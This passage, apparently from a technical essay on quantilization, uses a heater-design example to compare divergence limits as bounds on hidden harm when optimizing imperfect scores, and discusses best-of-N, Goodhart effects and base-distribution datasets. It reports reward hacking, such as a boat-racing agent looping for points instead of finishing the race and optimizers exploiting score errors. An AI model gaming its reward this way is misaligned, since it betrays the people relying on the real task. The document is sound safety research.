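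For any $\lambda$, the rule returns one design every time (unless there is a tie), so its ratio cap is $1/P(x^*)$ and its bound on hidden cost is $h/P(x^*)$. For the ceramic heater, this bound is $0.0001/0.0039$, or about 0.026. Now suppose engineers specify dimensions so finely that each heater in the table becomes a million slightly different, equally likely files. The penalty rises by the same amount for every file, so the rule still picks a ceramic heater, but the file it picks has a base probability of about four in a billion. The bound rises a millionfold, to about 26,000, while the quantilizer's bound stays at 0.01. Carey points out that in the limit of a continuous range of designs, every design has probability zero, so any rule that always picks one design has no bound.

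A total variation limit doesn't have this problem, since it compares the probabilities of sets of designs. If the total variation distance between $S$ and $P$ is at most $\delta$, the rule can move at most $\delta$ of probability from some designs to others. If no design has a hidden cost above $m$, the expected hidden cost is then at most $h + \delta m$.

The trouble is that when an agent maximizes its expected score under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest possible score become more likely than under the base, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. If a lower-scoring action had gained probability, the agent could move some of that gain to a top-scoring action and raise its expected score without increasing the distance, so it could not have been maximizing. The theorem holds even if the base is a perfect copy of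 trusted behaviour.

With $\delta = 0.01$, the heater company would move 0.01 of probability from the wire coil, the lowest-scoring design, to the heater with no cut-out. That heater's probability becomes 0.0101, about the same as under the quantilizer, but the average score rises only from 55.4 to 55.8. To match the quantilizer's average score of 84, the company would have to move about 68% of the probability, all of it to that heater. If a design outside the support scored higher, all the moved probability would go to that design instead.

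### KL budgets

Developers of language models commonly use KL divergence to keep a model close to a trusted one while they train it to score well. For a rule $S$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\|P) = \sum_x S(x) \log\frac{S(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Cohen and colleagues prefer it to total variation for safety because an outcome that is impossible under the base stays impossible under any rule with a finite KL divergence from it. (Their main theorem, about learned bases, is less reassuring.)

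A ratio cap of $1/q$ implies a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/q)$, which is 4.6 for $q = 1/100$. For the six heaters, the quantilizer's divergence is 4.19. The rule with the highest average score for a given limit on KL divergence multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a limit of 4.19, this rule averages about 86 points, two more than the quantilizer, but it returns the heater with no cut-out 5.6% of the time instead of 1%.

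The reason is that KL divergence is an average of the log ratio, so a rule can raise a few designs enormously if it rarely returns them. Whether this can do unlimited harm depends on how quickly large hidden costs become rare in the base distribution. If the distribution of hidden cost has tails as thin as a normal distribution's, then

$$\sum_x S(x)\,c(x) \le h + \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(S\|P)},$$

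where $\sigma$ measures the spread of hidden cost and is at least its standard deviation. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses this square-root law to limit how much a language model's average reward can rise, and gives a looser limit, linear in the KL divergence, for somewhat thicker tails. The mathematics is the same for hidden cost.

There is no such limit for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it and an arbitrarily large average. Their proof raises the total probability of outcomes above a very high level $t$ to about $M/t$, which adds at least about $M$ to the average.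 The KL divergence is roughly $M/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rises. It shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because outcomes above $t$ were originally common enough that the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

Suppose a human design has a $1/t^2$ chance of doing more than $t$ units of harm, for every $t$ above 1, so the average harm is 2. The probability of more than a billion units of harm is then $10^{-18}$. A rule that raised this probability to one in a million would have a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 from the base distribution, but its average harm would be about 2,002. The quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ could raise the probability to at most $10^{-16}$, and its average harm could never exceed 200.

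A finite list of designs can't strictly have a heavy tail, because harm can't exceed that of the worst design. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. Fire damage might be an example, since most heater fires scorch a carpet and a few destroy a whole building.

The theorem shows only that such rules exist, not that an optimizer would find them. But Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect that it would when the error in the score is heavy-tailed. If a system can adjust the real quality of its output, how often it exploits an error in the score, and how severe those exploits are, then under a fixed KL budget it can raise its score a great deal by making the exploits more severe. Giving up some quality frees part of the budget for this. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models,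 the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and most of the tests suggested light tails. This is some comfort for language models, but the distribution of rewards for text has no bearing on the distribution of fire damage.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a special case. It proves that a Rényi limit keeps the reward from being inflated without limit for "sub-Weibull" tails, which can be heavier than exponential but not as heavy as the $1/t^2$ in the example. The logarithm of the ratio cap is the strictest Rényi divergence, and the cap limits expected harm for any tail with a finite average.

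### What heavy tails do to a quantilizer

A quantilizer keeps its bound on harm when errors have heavy tails, but it may stop being useful. Kwa and colleagues write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is an independent error, and study the average of $V$ among options that score above a threshold. A quantilizer selects options this way, and its threshold rises as $q$ shrinks. If $X$ has a sufficiently heavier tail than $V$, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average for the whole base as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. If the errors instead have very thin tails and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

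If the errors are heavy-tailed, a company that chose a tiny $q$ would get heaters no better than ordinary ones, with a much weaker guarantee about harm.

Thin tails may not be enough if the errors depend on the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The score has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for middling options, those within one standard deviation of the average, and is exact for the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling options with lucky errors, and the average true value of the selection goes to zero, which is also the base average. A heater simulation that was accurate for unusual designs and noisy for common ones could make a quantilizer fail in the same way.

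### Chi-squared limits

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does:

$$\chi^2(S\|P) = \sum_x S(x)\left(\frac{S(x)}{P(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x \frac{\big(S(x) - P(x)\big)^2}{P(x)}.$$

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to limit how far true performance can fall when an agent optimizes an imperfect score. The central step of their proof also gives a bound on hidden cost. Since $S$ and $P$ both add up to 1, subtracting $h$ from every hidden cost changes nothing in the difference between their averages, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

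$$\sum_x \big(S(x)-P(x)\big)\big(c(x)-h\big) = \sum_x \frac{S(x)-P(x)}{\sqrt{P(x)}}\,\sqrt{P(x)}\,\big(c(x)-h\big) \le \sqrt{\chi^2(S\|P)}\;\sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of hidden cost among human designs. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $h + \sigma_c\sqrt{\chi^2(S\|P)}$. The bound holds for hidden benefits as well as harms, but it requires knowing $\sigma_c$, and the rule must never return a design outside the support of $P$.

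Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem itself uses the correlation $r$ between score and true value across the base distribution. If $g$ is the rise in average score, in standard deviations, then the rise in average true value, also in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(S\|P)}\right).$$

For the quantilizer and the six heaters, $g$ is 4.7 and the chi-squared divergence is 69. If the correlation $r is above about 0.82, the bound is positive, so the quantilizer's heaters are better on average than human-designed ones even after the hidden costs.

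Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case for a given correlation. For the heaters, it becomes positive at the same value of $r$ as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but it is less pessimistic elsewhere. At a correlation of 0.6, true value could fall by up to 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 under the bound. They also confirm that the true reward can be arbitrarily bad in places the base never reaches.

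A company could easily be wrong about the correlation. Suppose a hazardous heater does harm equal to 10,000 points of score, and the score otherwise equals true value. Across all human designs, the correlation between score and true value is then about zero, because the rare hazards account for nearly all the variation in true value. But a sample of 300 human designs has a 97% chance of containing no hazardous heater, and in such a sample the correlation is 1.

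Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control, language model training and a small grid of squares. In the glucose simulation, where the score overemphasized the cost of insulin, the true result (in thousands, where higher is better) was $-599$ with no penalty, $-72.6$ for the base policy, $-48.9$ with the best KL penalty and $-47.6$ with the best chi-squared penalty. Chi-squared did at least slightly better than KL in every simulation except the pandemic. The penalty results use the strength that gave the best true result, and a company that couldn't measure true value would have no way to choose that strength.

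A suitable penalty strength may not exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three kinds of agent in small simulated worlds: a safe one, one that exploits a flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no weight on a penalty for distance from the safe agent ranked the agent trained on the true reward above both others. A ratio cap also fails to distinguish good novelty from bad. The quantilizer raises the probability of the excellent ceramic heater and of the one with no cut-out by the same factor of 100.

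### The limits side by side

The table compares the four limits using the six heaters. The fourth column shows the chance that the best-scoring rule under each limit returns the heater with no cut-out, when the limit is loosened until that rule averages 84 points, like the quantilizer. The last column shows the highest chance that any rule could give that heater when each limit is set to the quantilizer's value on that measure, regardless of the rule's average score.

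| Limit on | Bound on expected hidden cost | Assumption about hidden cost | Hazard at a score of 84 | Highest possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | $h/q$ | Never negative | 1% | 1% |
| Chi-squared | $h + \sigma_c\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Known standard deviation | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| KL divergence | $h + \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ | Thin tails, known spread | 4.6% | 53% |
| Total variation | $h + \delta m$ | Between zero and a known maximum | 68% | 98% |

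The ratio cap gives the lowest figures here because the hazard is rare and concentrated in one design. In the earlier example where every heater stirs up the same dust, the chi-squared bound is lower, because $\sigma_c$ is zero and the bound is $h$ itself.

A quantilizer gives the company both bounds, because its chi-squared divergence is at most $1/q - 1$. If hidden cost is never negative, its expected value is at most the lower of $h/q$ and $h + \sigma_c\sqrt{1/q - 1}$. For $q = 1/100$, the second is lower when the standard deviation of hidden cost is less than about ten times its average. For the fire hazard, the standard deviation is about a hundred times the average, so $h/q$ is lower.

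## Choosing the fraction, drawing samples and designs made of many parts

Both of these bounds and the average score rise as $q$ falls, so the company has to decide how much risk to accept for a better heater. If the scores of human designs follow a normal distribution, the average score of the top fraction $q$ is $\varphi(z)/q$ standard deviations above the mean of all human designs, where $z$ is the threshold in standard deviations from the mean and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$.

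| Fraction $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Bound on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.76 | $10h$ |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | $100h$ |
| 1/1,000 | 3.37 | $1{,}000h$ |

Cutting $q$ from 1 to 1/10 gains 1.76 standard deviations of score. Cutting it to 1/100 gains another 0.91, and cutting it to 1/1,000 another 0.70, although the bound on harm rises tenfold each time.

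### The best fraction when harm has a price

Suppose the company can express harm in points of score. A quantilizer then guarantees its average score minus the bound on hidden cost:

$$G(q) = \frac{1}{q}\left(\int_0^q u(p)\,dp - h\right),$$

where $u(p)$ is the score a fraction $p$ of the way down the ranked base distribution. Differentiating gives

$$G'(q) = \frac{u(q) - G(q)}{q}.$$

Keeping slightly more of the base therefore raises the guarantee as long as the extra designs score more than the guarantee itself, much as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it beats that average. At the best $q$, the threshold $t$ equals $G(q)$, which rearranges to

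$$h = \sum_x P(x)\,\max\big(U(x) - t,\, 0\big).$$

The company should lower the threshold until the average amount by which human designs' scores exceed it equals the base rate of harm, counting designs that don't exceed it as zero. If the average is still below the base rate when the threshold reaches the lowest score on the list, the company should copy its engineers.

For the six heaters, suppose a seriously hazardous design does harm worth 1,000 points, so $h = 0.1$. The best fraction is then 0.016, which keeps the four highest-scoring designs whole and guarantees 76 points, compared with 74 for the usual $q = 1/100$. If the harm is worth 10,000 points, the best fraction is 1/2, which drops only the wire coil and guarantees 59 points, compared with 54 for copying the engineers and $-16$ for $q = 1/100$. If the harm is worth more than about 53,600 points, the company should copy its engineers.

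No rule with the same ratio cap scores higher than a quantilizer, so varying $q$ gives all the best trade-offs between score and the guaranteed limit on harm, as the forum post *when to use quantilization* points out.

The company will probably know $h$ only roughly, so it is safer to keep too much of the base than too little. With normally distributed scores, $q = 1/100$ is best when $h$ is about 0.0034 standard deviations of score, and it guarantees an expected score 2.33 standard deviations above the base average. With the same $h$, $q = 1/10$ would still guarantee 1.72 standard deviations above the average, but $q = 1/1{,}000$ would guarantee only a score slightly below it.

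Everitt and colleagues derive an explicit formula from different assumptions. Rewards run from 0 to 1, at most a share $x$ of states give a false reward, and the true reward in those states may be zero. For every threshold $\delta$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of states must offer a reward of $\delta$ or more. An agent that picks at random above the threshold then gets at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{x}{1-\delta}\right)$$

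on average, which is highest at $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{x}$. At that threshold, the agent is sure of having at least the top $\sqrt{x}$ of states to choose from. With $x$ = 1/10,000, as in the heater example, that share is 1/100. However, the worst outcome in this model is a reward of zero, and a house fire is much worse than a heater that gives no heat, so the heater company would probably want a larger fraction.

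The formula also depends on high rewards being common. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 tiles, where one tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8. With four goal tiles, the average true reward was 0.765 at that threshold and 0.738 at a threshold of 0.2, a difference well within the variation between runs. With one goal tile, the average was 0.049 at the 0.8 threshold and 0.378 at the lower one. A standard learning agent that maximized the observed reward got 0.03 or less in every version.

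### Fractions that are too wide or too narrow

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pictures the options as points on a graph of hidden harm against score. Most of them form a large cluster with ordinary scores and low harm. A thinner band has higher scores and still low harm, and a very thin tip has the highest scores and high harm. A well-chosen fraction consists mostly of options from the band. If the fraction is too large, most draws come from the cluster and the results are mediocre, and if it is too small, only the harmful options in the tip remain.

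The six heaters have this shape. With $q = 1/2$, the quantilizer returns the oil-filled heater 97% of the time. With $q = 1/10{,}000$, it always returns the heater with no cut-out.

In another of Armstrong's pictures, every high score comes with high hidden harm. No fraction works there, because the score itself is bad. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the average true reward under the base is 0.31. One score overrates two rare, poor outputs. Optimizing it moderately raises the true reward to about 0.67, but optimizing it harder lowers the true reward to 0.40. Another score overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base, and selecting by it makes the results worse from the start. Even a method with a built-in limit on optimization ended with a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87.

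Armstrong suggests keeping every option whose score is within some percentage of the best, instead of a fixed share of the base. This makes a mediocre selection less likely but a harmful one more likely. With a margin of 10%, the heater company would keep the ceramic heater and the one with no cut-out, and 1 draw in 40 would be hazardous. If no engineer had designed a ceramic heater, the company would draw the heater with no cut-out every time at the same margin. The rule's ratio cap is not fixed, because it depends on how many human designs score near the top.

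He also suggests capping the score at a level that some safe option can easily reach. Suppose the company counts every score above 80 as 80. The four best heaters then tie, and the quantilizer chooses among them in proportion to their base probability. The chance of a hazardous heater falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the average heat per dollar falls only from 84 to 82.5.

A company must give up more score the further the harmful options outscore the good ones. Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. It scored only about 20% more than a winning run, so they estimate that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose from a wide range of winning runs.

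### The objection that a quantilizer is a maximizer with a short message

A quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ resembles a maximizer that can send only $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of information. A maximizer that receives a numbered list of 100 random human designs and can reply only with a number from the list will do about as well as the quantilizer.

For some bases, the comparison also works in the other direction. If a random strategy has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of carrying out any particular $n$-bit instruction, then strategies that carry out the best such instruction make up about $2^{-n}$ of the base. A quantilizer with a fraction of that size must therefore do about as well as someone who follows that instruction. Critics conclude that quantilization is just another way to restrict an AI system's output, which safety researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

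But a quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If the base for a coffee-making robot is random motor commands, nearly all of them leave the robot twitching on the floor. Getting coffee then requires an extremely small $q$, which makes the bound on harm too loose to be useful. If the base is people operating the robot with a joystick, and half of them manage to make coffee, $q = 1/4$ is enough. This is two bits of optimization, and expected harm is at most four times that of the base.

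The number of bits measures how strongly the rule selects, but the harm depends on the base distribution it selects from. A quantilizer will hardly ever leave out the earth wire if engineers almost never do, even though "leave out the earth wire" is a short instruction.

Everitt and colleagues describe a base that fails in this way. If an agent chooses at random among high-reward policies (complete plans of behaviour), and many of them lead to the same falsely rewarded state, it will mostly choose policies that lead there. Their general version of the agent therefore selects policies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states. They offer it only for theoretical purposes, since it would have to evaluate every policy first.

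### Drawing from a limited number of samples

The heater company can't list every design its engineers might produce, but it can collect a sample. Suppose it draws $M$ designs from $P$, scores them, keeps the best $k$ and picks one of those at random. Whatever the other samples look like, it picks any particular one with a probability of at most $1/k$. If $x_i$ is the $i$th sample, the probability of returning design $x$ is therefore

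$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \Pr(x_i = x \text{ and the program picks sample } i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{k}\,P(x) \;=\; \frac{M}{k}\,P(x).$$

The ratio cap is $M/k$ and expected hidden cost is at most $(M/k)\,h$. Neither bound needs an allowance for sampling error, and the samples don't have to be independent, as long as each one comes from $P$. A company that instead estimated the threshold from old designs and accepted the first new design above it would not have this guarantee. If it thought 1% of designs passed the threshold but only 0.1% did, its real cap would be 1,000 instead of 100.

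Small samples lower the average score somewhat. With normally distributed scores, the exact quantilizer for $q = 1/100$ averages 2.67 standard deviations above the base. Picking from the top 10 of 1,000 samples averages 2.65, and taking the best of 100 averages 2.51. All three have a ratio cap of 100.

Developers of language models widely use best-of-N, which takes the best of $N$ samples and has a ratio cap of $N$. It scores lower on average than a quantilizer with the same cap because its samples may include nothing from the top $1/N$ of designs, which happens 37% of the time when $N$ is 100. With the six heaters, best-of-100 returns the heater with no cut-out almost exactly 1% of the time, like the quantilizer. But it returns the oil-filled heater 20% of the time, which the quantilizer never does, and its average score is 79, compared with the quantilizer's 84.

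*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant, best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is random. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it returns a score of $x$ with density $(\lambda x + 1)\,e^{\lambda(x-1)}$. The ratio cap is the maximum density, $\lambda + 1$, which occurs at the top score. A company could use this variant to set a cap that isn't a whole number.

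Each sample must be scored, and some scores take a lot of computation. The stent redesign was limited to fifteen simulations, which would allow a fraction no smaller than 1/15. If scores are normally distributed, the best of fifteen samples is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. A program that can't score $1/q$ samples has to search instead, improving promising designs step by step, and the counting argument then doesn't bound how much it raises the probability of any design.

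### What happens to best-of-N as N grows

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that language models' performance under best-of-N commonly rises and then falls as $N$ increases. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall. The true reward and the score both lie between 0 and $R$, and $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the score over the base. Best-of-N competes with a good target policy $S^*$. The coverage $C$ is the average of $S^*(x)/P(x)$ over outputs drawn from the target, which is one more than the chi-squared divergence. Once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant multiple of

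$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The part with $N$ in the denominator shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the target's. The part with $\sqrt{N}$ grows because of the ratio cap. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any output by at most $N$, so it multiplies the mean squared error by at most $N$ and the root of that error by at most $\sqrt{N}$. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows this way.

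The best $N$ balances the two parts, and the worst-case shortfall is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the score became 1,000 times as accurate, the worst-case shortfall would shrink by a factor of 1,000 for the best possible method but only about 100 for best-of-N. Best-of-N comes close to the best possible result when the target has a ratio cap, as a quantilizer does, and $N$ is somewhat larger than that cap.

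Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each base probability by a weight that is zero up to a cut-off score $\lambda$ and then rises in a straight line:

$$S(x) = P(x)\,\max\left(\frac{U(x)-\lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right).$$

The program uses a batch of samples to find the $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then goes through the samples, accepting each with a chance proportional to its weight, and stops at the first one it accepts. The rule is the exact optimum under a chi-squared penalty of strength $\beta$, and its ratio cap is roughly $R/\beta$. Because $\beta$ sets the cap, drawing more samples brings the program closer to the intended distribution without raising the cap, whereas in best-of-N more samples do raise it.

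The sloping rule increases the weight gradually, whereas a quantilizer's weight jumps from zero to $1/q$ at the threshold. For the six heaters with a ratio cap of 100, the sloping rule has a cut-off of 61.75 and averages 83.5 points, compared with 84 for the quantilizer. Both have a 1% chance of a hazard.

Huang and colleagues tested the remedy on questions with checkable answers, using 8,192 samples for each question. On GSM8K, a set of elementary school mathematics problems, they used the small language model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model. Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single random answer, while their method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and their method gained 12.4%. On harder mathematics problems with that reward model, their method gained 26.7% and best-of-N gained 21.7%. Many of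 the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they chose the best $\beta$ for it but did not choose the best $N$ for best-of-N.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether average reward is the right measure. They instead use win-rate, which is how often one answer beats another. Best-of-N does better by this measure, though with large samples it can still exploit errors in the score. They propose a variant that provably avoids this, and prove that earlier remedies are suboptimal for win-rate. Win-rate suits chat answers, which people often judge in pairs. It suits heaters less well, because a loss counts the same whether the heater rattles or burns down the house.

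### Choosing the parts separately

The company could run a separate quantilizer on each part of the heater, such as the casing, the element and the plug. If each hazard comes from a single part, such as a badly fitted plug, the expected harm from each part is at most $1/q$ times its base rate. Adding these up, the expected harm from the whole heater is at most $h/q$.

But some hazards come from combinations. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 chooses a very thin plastic casing, and one in 1,000 chooses a very hot element. Each is safe without the other, both raise the score, and engineers choose them independently, so one human-designed heater in a million has both. A quantilizer applied to each part separately with $q = 1/100$ can choose the thin casing one time in 10 and the hot element one time in 10, so 1 heater in 100 has both, which is 10,000 times the human rate. A quantilizer that ranks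 whole heaters, with the same $q$, returns the combination at most 1 time in 10,000.

Quantilizing $m$ parts separately caps the ratio for the whole design at $q^{-m}$, while quantilizing the design as a whole caps it at $1/q$. The two methods also differ greatly in score. Suppose a design has ten parts whose scores are independent, follow the same normal distribution and add up to the total.

| Method | Ratio cap for the whole design | Gain in total score, in standard deviations of one part's score |
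|---|---|---|
| Whole design, $q = 1/100$ | 100 | 8.4 |
| Each part, $q = 0.63$ | 100 | 6.0 |
| Each part, $q = 1/100$ | $10^{20}$ | 26.7 |

A company that quantilizes each part separately can keep the overall cap at 100 by using a much larger fraction, but it then gains less than it would by ranking whole designs. The gain of 26.7 comes with almost no protection against bad combinations of parts.

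Even the cap of $q^{-m}$ assumes that engineers choose the parts independently. In practice, they would avoid putting a thin plastic casing around a very hot element. If only one heater in a billion had both, quantilizing the parts separately could produce the combination 1 time in 100, a ten-million-fold increase. If no engineer ever combined them, there would be no cap. To keep the cap of $q^{-m}$, the program has to choose each part from what engineers use with the parts already in place.

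A sensible compromise is to group the parts that affect one another. The company could quantilize the casing, element and cut-out as a unit and the plug separately. The cap is then $1/q$ for any hazard within a group, but the grouping requires knowing which parts interact.

Taylor gives an extreme example of an unexpected interaction between choices. A program buys or sells one share every minute. People make each choice about half the time, so quantilizing can at most double the probability of either one. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the result as software. Some sequence of ordinary trades could therefore launch a dangerous program. Taylor considers such an accident unlikely when each choice is quantilized independently, but the example shows that the total harm isn't always the sum of the harms from each choice.

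### Repeated decisions

MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. Suppose a program sets a heater's power every minute for a month, making 43,200 decisions. Quantilizing the month as a whole with $q = 1/100$ keeps the cap at 100, but if the scores for each minute are independent and normal, the average gain is only 0.013 standard deviations per minute. Quantilizing each minute separately raises the average gain to 2.67 standard deviations per minute, but it also raises the cap for the month to $100^{43{,}200}$.

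Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, studies a way between these extremes. The program moves through a finite set of states, such as combinations of room temperature and casing temperature, and its choices affect which state comes next. The hidden cost belongs to the states, and harm builds up according to how much time the program spends in each, with later time counting for less. The relevant ratio is then

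$$\rho = \max_s \frac{\text{share of time the program spends in state } s}{\text{share of time people spend in state } s},$$

and the program's expected hidden cost is at most $\rho$ times that of the people it imitates. Suppose human operators let the casing overheat for one minute in 10,000. A program with $\rho = 100$ does so for at most one minute in 100, however many decisions it makes.

The best policy maximizes expected score minus a penalty proportional to $\rho$. It usually has to be random, like a quantilizer, but it can base each choice on the current state alone. Kosoy proves that a computer can find it exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the weight given to each time step is a constant fraction of the weight given to the step before.

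The protection depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes only the current temperatures, the cap doesn't cover a casing that becomes brittle after hundreds of heating cycles. Adding the number of past heating cycles to the state would cover it, but would also create many more states and leave less freedom to improve the score. If the state recorded the entire history, the cap would again apply to whole histories, and the program would again gain almost nothing per minute.

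## What distribution a record of human designs represents

The guarantees so far assume a base distribution $P$ that someone already trusts, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a distribution would come from. The heater company would need a sample of designs from engineers working to its own brief, and nobody keeps such a sample. Companies do have records of designs, but people compiled them for other purposes, and those purposes affect which designs the records contain.

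### Four kinds of record

A patent describes an invention that someone wants to protect, but the applicant usually doesn't have to build it first, and nobody updates the patent if the product later causes a fire. Researchers already extract designs from patents in bulk. For example, *A review of SARS-CoV-2 drug repurposing* describes SureChEMBL, a database of compounds taken from patents. Patents also over-represent new designs. Oil-filled and wire coil heaters make up 98% of human designs in the earlier table, but nobody could patent an ordinary one today.

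Shared files from computer-aided design (CAD) software are easier to collect. Koch, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *ABC*, gathered over a million models in four months from the public files of Onshape, a web-based design tool. Onshape doesn't curate these files. Many are duplicates, and many are just a plane, a box or a cylinder, probably made by beginners learning the software. Koch and colleagues developed filters for defective shapes, but the collection has no category labels, so a company couldn't pick out the heaters. It also doesn't record whether anyone built the objects or was hurt by them.

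*DeepCAD* (Wu, Xiao and Zheng, 2021) turned part of ABC into training data for a generative model. It kept only the 178,238 models that a designer had made by sketching flat outlines and extruding them into solids. The collection therefore has no rounded or bevelled edges made with the usual tools, as *GenCAD* (2024) points out. *GenCAD* filtered the collection again, keeping the 168,674 models that a standard geometry program could turn into solids. *DeepCAD* also rescaled every model to fit the same cube, so a heater and a doll's-house copy of it become the same file. It then rounded each model's dimensions to 256 levels. For a heater half a metre wide, the levels are about 2 mm apart, which is coarse for the gap between a live wire and a metal casing.

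*Fusion 360 Gallery* (Willis, Pu and colleagues, 2020) started from about 20,000 designs that users of another CAD program had submitted to an online gallery, and ended with 8,625. It split assemblies into parts, so the blade of a pocket knife becomes a separate design, without the handle it folds into. To keep more data, it also suppressed operations other than sketching and extruding. If an engineer had rounded the edge of a grille so that it wouldn't cut anyone, the edge in the dataset would be sharp. The sharp-edged grille may lie outside the support of $P$, where the bound doesn't apply.

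Records of products that people bought are closer to what the company needs. Each design passed whatever tests and approvals the market required, and customers had a chance to find its faults. Some of this information is public for medicines. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* uses the agency's database of drug labels, in which a boxed warning marks a severe or life-threatening side effect. But product records leave out designs that companies abandoned, and a product may lack a warning only because few people have used it.

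ChEMBL, a public database of bioactive molecules, combines several kinds of record. ChEMBL (2026) announced a release with nearly three million compounds and called the scientific literature its backbone. Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL*, describe three groups in an earlier release:

- About 2.4 million research compounds are included because someone measured their activity in a laboratory, for instance whether they block a certain protein.
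- About 14,000 clinical candidates are drugs in development, and they have no safety warning data.
- About 4,000 approved drugs may have a boxed warning or a note that a regulator withdrew them.

The release flags 202 drugs as withdrawn for safety reasons, which is about 1 in 20 of the approved drugs but about 1 in 12,000 of the whole database. Using the second figure as a rate of harm means counting over two million compounds as harmless when hardly any of them were ever given to a patient, so it is less reassuring than the heater's base rate.

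The number of withdrawals also depends on how withdrawal is defined. ChEMBL flags a drug only if regulators withdrew it for all doses, patients and uses. *Pretrained transformer models for predicting the withdrawal of drugs from the market* counts a drug if even one country removed, banned or rejected it for any reason. One of its sources lists 626 withdrawn or discontinued drugs.

Most entries in protein databases are natural proteins, including some found in venoms, so these databases reflect little of human designers' caution.

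| Record | How a design gets in | Built or tested? | Harm recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Someone wants to protect it | Not necessarily | No |
| Shared CAD files | Someone uploads it | Usually unknown | No |
| Products sold | It passes the required tests and reaches the market | Yes | Sometimes |
| ChEMBL research compounds | Someone reports a laboratory measurement | Tested for activity | Only if it is also a drug |

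### Filters

A company can change $P$ a great deal by deciding which designs to keep. The reasoning behind the quantilizer bound also limits how much harm this can do. If a filter keeps a share $s$ of the record, each remaining design becomes $1/s$ times as probable. The base rate of harm is then at most $h/s$, where $h$ is the rate for the full record, and the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most

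$$\frac{h}{s\,q}.$$

DeepCAD kept about 18% of the roughly one million models in ABC, so this filter could have made any kind of harm up to 5.6 times as common in DeepCAD as in ABC. By contrast, a filter that discards only 1% of a record can raise the rate of harm by a factor of at most 1.01.

This is a good reason to remove designs that people meant to be dangerous, as long as someone has labelled them. ChEMBL (2025) added tables that classify pesticides, which chemists design to kill. Suppose pesticides make up 0.5% of a chemical record and rank highest when a company looking for a medicine scores compounds on potency. With $q = 1/100$, half of the quantilizer's picks would be pesticides. Removing them first would raise the rate of any other harm by at most 0.5%.

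Rejected drafts are a harder case. Suppose heater engineers reject four drafts for every design they finish, and 1 in 500 of the rejected drafts is seriously hazardous. Including the drafts raises the base rate from 0.0001 to

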